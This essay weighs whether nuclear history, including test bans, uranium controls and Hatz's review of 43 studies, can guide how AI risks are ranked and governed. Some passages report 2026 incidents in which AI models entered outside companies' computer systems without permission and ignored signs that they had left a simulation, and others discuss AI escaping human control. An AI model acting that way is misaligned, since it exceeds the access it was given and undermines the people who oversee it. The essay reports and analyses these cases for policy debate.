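AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear fission, which supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). The journalist Dylan Matthews points out in Marketplace's *What our nuclear history can teach us about AI* (2023) that the more useful AI is, the less people will want to restrain it. Slowing AI down to prevent a catastrophe would mean giving up medicines and cheaper services as well as a weapon, whereas governments gave up no such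 benefits when they stopped testing bombs in the air.

AI's many uses make it harder to deal with present harms first. Fallout was largely one problem, and one treaty removed most of it. AI can do harm wherever people use it, from hiring to fraud, and new uses will bring new harms. A government that waited until it had dealt with all of them would never start working to prevent a catastrophe.

The ease of copying AI models does less to settle which dangers should get attention first. Once a developer has published a model, nobody can recall it, and Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little further training. Makrehchi concludes that rules for AI must work at "software speed" and that treaties may be too slow. These are strong reasons to check models before release, but they apply as much to a model that makes fake intimate images as to one that helps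 design a biological weapon, so they don't justify putting either danger first.

### Uranium and chips

Inspectors can control nuclear weapons partly because bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency can define a "significant quantity" of each and check that no such amount has gone missing. Panda doubts that anyone could define a comparable amount of compute, because data and training methods also affect how dangerous a model is.

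Physical measurements have also helped inspectors check finished weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but allowed another that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can identify a harmful AI model this way, but Fujimoto and Benz still think nuclear arms control is the best precedent available.

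Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best ones, using machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China, according to AI Frontiers, and researchers keep finding ways to do more with less computing. Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), argues that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions can cause only a short delay.

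A delay of a few months may help more than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. At the pace METR measured in 2026, AI could become much more capable in that time, so a short delay could give hospitals and software companies a useful chance to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that such a delay can help defenders, but they want governments to put most of their effort into the defences themselves.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, argues that a governance system like the one for nuclear weapons may suit AI that could do serious and widespread harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. Training a frontier model seems to meet these conditions, but running a stolen copy on a few machines does not. The comparison with uranium therefore works best before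 a developer has finished a model, and gets much weaker once other people have copies.

How much the two kinds of danger compete depends partly on whether governments could prevent a catastrophe by watching a small number of chip buyers. If they could, this would take little from work on bias or fraud. If they can't, they will have to protect schools, power grids and hospitals from attack, which costs far more but also reduces harm that is already happening.

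### One remedy for near and distant harms

A complete ban on nuclear tests would have reduced both kinds of nuclear danger. It would have ended most fallout and stopped the underground tests that helped American engineers improve their missiles.

The negotiators could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they settled for the part of the test ban that dealt with fallout. When campaigners back a single remedy for two dangers, politicians are likely to adopt the easier part and leave the rest.

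Narayanan and Kapoor list AI measures that should help whether or not a catastrophe is likely, including transparency rules, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. If a law required developers to report within a few days whenever a model entered an outside computer system without permission, as several did in 2026, the system's owners could look for damage and repair the weakness. Other developers could check their own tests for the same mistake. Regulators would also learn how often models ignore signs that they have left a simulation, which is useful evidence about loss of control.

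The details of a reporting law would matter. One study in Hatz's review recommends that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable. A company that decides afterwards has a reason to call its own incident minor. Even a good reporting law would not reduce water use, or give warning of a catastrophe that no smaller incident preceded.

Some measures reduce one danger but make the other worse, so people deciding on them cannot avoid ranking the dangers. Publishing powerful models lets more companies compete and more people defend themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour it if AI is an ordinary technology. They accept that it could also release a system nobody can control. Restricting such models to a few companies might contain that system, but it would give those companies more power.

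### Hatz's review of 43 studies

Hatz examined how researchers have used nuclear history to think about AI governance. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work that mentioned both subjects, then followed up the reference lists. Hatz included studies that were mainly about AI's risks or governance and explicitly drew on nuclear technology or its history. Hatz excluded work that did not examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, made no recommendations about AI, or only asked for existing law to cover particular uses of AI.

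Hatz divided the 43 studies that remained into four problem areas.

| Problem area | Example of a lesson for AI |
|---|---|
| Early development of a powerful technology | A shock can briefly make radical proposals politically possible |
| International security and strategy | Spending on safety can raise the overall risk if it encourages countries to deploy immature systems sooner |
| International institutions and agreements | Inspectors may find it easier to check chips than software |
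| Domestic safety rules | Developers should have to show that risks are below a limit set in advance |

Hatz argues that several uses of the nuclear analogy do not require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely, in response to critics who often say the two are too different for the comparison to be useful. Researchers can adapt concepts from nuclear strategy, such as deterrence. Under one proposal, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", countries would hold back from seeking dominance in AI because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. People can also learn from history which policies to avoid, and plans as ambitious as the Acheson–Lilienthal report make it easier to propose something equally ambitious for AI.

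Hatz included only studies that draw on a nuclear case and make recommendations, which limits what they can show about the value of the analogy. Such studies will mostly come from people who think the comparison is useful. People who looked at nuclear history and decided it had nothing to offer would probably have written about something else.

### Testing Hatz's answer

Hatz's answer works fairly well against Klyman and Piliero. They say copying the nuclear playbook will not prevent the most dangerous uses of AI, but they reach this conclusion by comparing the two technologies in detail, and they borrow the idea of permissive action links. They also recommend looking at cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons, where countries have agreed to limit their use of technologies they could not keep others from acquiring.

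But a warning from history also requires some resemblance between the two cases. The failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if today's rivals would react roughly as Stalin did. If AI is too different for a nuclear success to carry over, a nuclear failure might not carry over either. People can learn that software is hard to inspect by studying software, and nuclear history gives them at most a reason to check.

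Hatz counts a RAND study by Boudreaux and colleagues among the 43 and also cites it for the criticism that people disagree about AI's risks. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They think the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of the bomb. They consider a similar agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers agree on what "AI stability" means.

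If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, making people more afraid of an AI catastrophe will not be enough to produce a treaty. But their argument is based on the nuclear case, and AI differs from it in one way that may make agreement easier. The United States was not vulnerable to a Soviet bomb in 1946, but an AI that escaped human control could threaten its own country as much as a rival's. Leaders who believed in that danger would have a shared interest from the start, though many of them don't currently believe in it.

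Narayanan and Kapoor make the most serious criticism, which is that AI resembles electricity more than the bomb. If so, they argue, risks such as inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than catastrophe. They also think trying to stop AI's spread would do harm, because a few companies would gain power and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everyone who relied on it. Hatz's point about bold proposals does not answer this criticism, because a bold proposal can be harmful, and the nuclear comparison may make a harmful one seem reasonable.

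Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence depends partly on how they expect organisations to behave. They argue that dangerous systems will fail in small tasks before anyone trusts them with large ones. In their example, a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. The break-ins of 2026 show a gap in this argument, because a mistake let the models reach real companies' computers without anyone deciding to trust them with that access. The limited damage somewhat supports the view that institutions can cope, but the same kind of mistake could be much worse with a more capable model.

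None of Hatz's four areas is about which danger deserves attention first, and the defence of loose analogies does not extend easily to that question. Campaigners can learn from nuclear history that they may lose supporters once a local harm disappears, because that lesson requires only that it could happen again. Arguing that AI catastrophe should come first because nuclear war did, or that present harms should because fallout did, means applying a conclusion about nuclear weapons directly to AI. That requires a close resemblance between the two, which Hatz says the other uses do not need.

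### One history, told by survivors

Even if AI were very similar to nuclear weapons, the comparison would still be limited because there has been only one nuclear age. Hatz reports that Zaidi and Dafoe raise this problem, along with possible biases in the historical record. Hatz also reports Ord's point that history does not show what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can check, for example, whether the campaign against nuclear weapons would have lasted longer without the test ban of the 1960s.

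The absence of nuclear war illustrates how little one case can establish. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb 77 years ago. If the chance of a nuclear war between the superpowers had been *r* in every year since, the probability of getting through all 77 without one would be

(1 − *r*)⁷⁷

| Yearly risk (*r*) | Chance of 77 years without a war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
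| 5% | 2% |

The absence of nuclear war so far makes a yearly risk of 5% look unlikely. But it is only about twice as probable if the yearly risk is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so it is weak evidence for choosing between those two figures. The difference matters because over the next century they would mean about a 10% and a 63% chance of nuclear war. The real risk also varied from year to year and was presumably much higher in October 1962.

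Survivorship bias makes the record even less informative, because only people whose world survived can study nuclear history. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, historians would find no such war in the record, however dangerous the period had been. The effect is weaker for a war that left survivors, as most estimates suggest a nuclear war would, but it is complete for extinction. Nobody could look back on an extinction caused by AI. False warnings of human extinction in the past are therefore very weak evidence about the next one.

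The record of nearer harms is incomplete for different reasons, including secrecy about fallout from Trinity and the difficulty of counting slow-developing cancers. The history that people now use to rank the dangers may therefore understate both, and there is no good way to tell which it understates more.

Panda notes that specialists have argued for decades over whether deterrence works, what happens when more countries get the bomb and whether leaders could keep a nuclear war limited. Whether someone sees nuclear policy as a success to copy or as a warning depends on whether they think deterrence kept the peace or the world was lucky.

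Writers also have to choose which technology to compare with AI. Fujimoto and Benz say they use nuclear arms control partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. That makes their argument easier to follow, but it doesn't show that nuclear weapons are the closest match. Kapoor and Narayanan point to encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. The US government restricted its export because criminals might use it, but courts and later administrations relaxed the rules, and online banking now depends on it. A person who started from encryption would probably conclude that governments exaggerate distant dangers, while one who started from Hiroshima would worry that they act too late.
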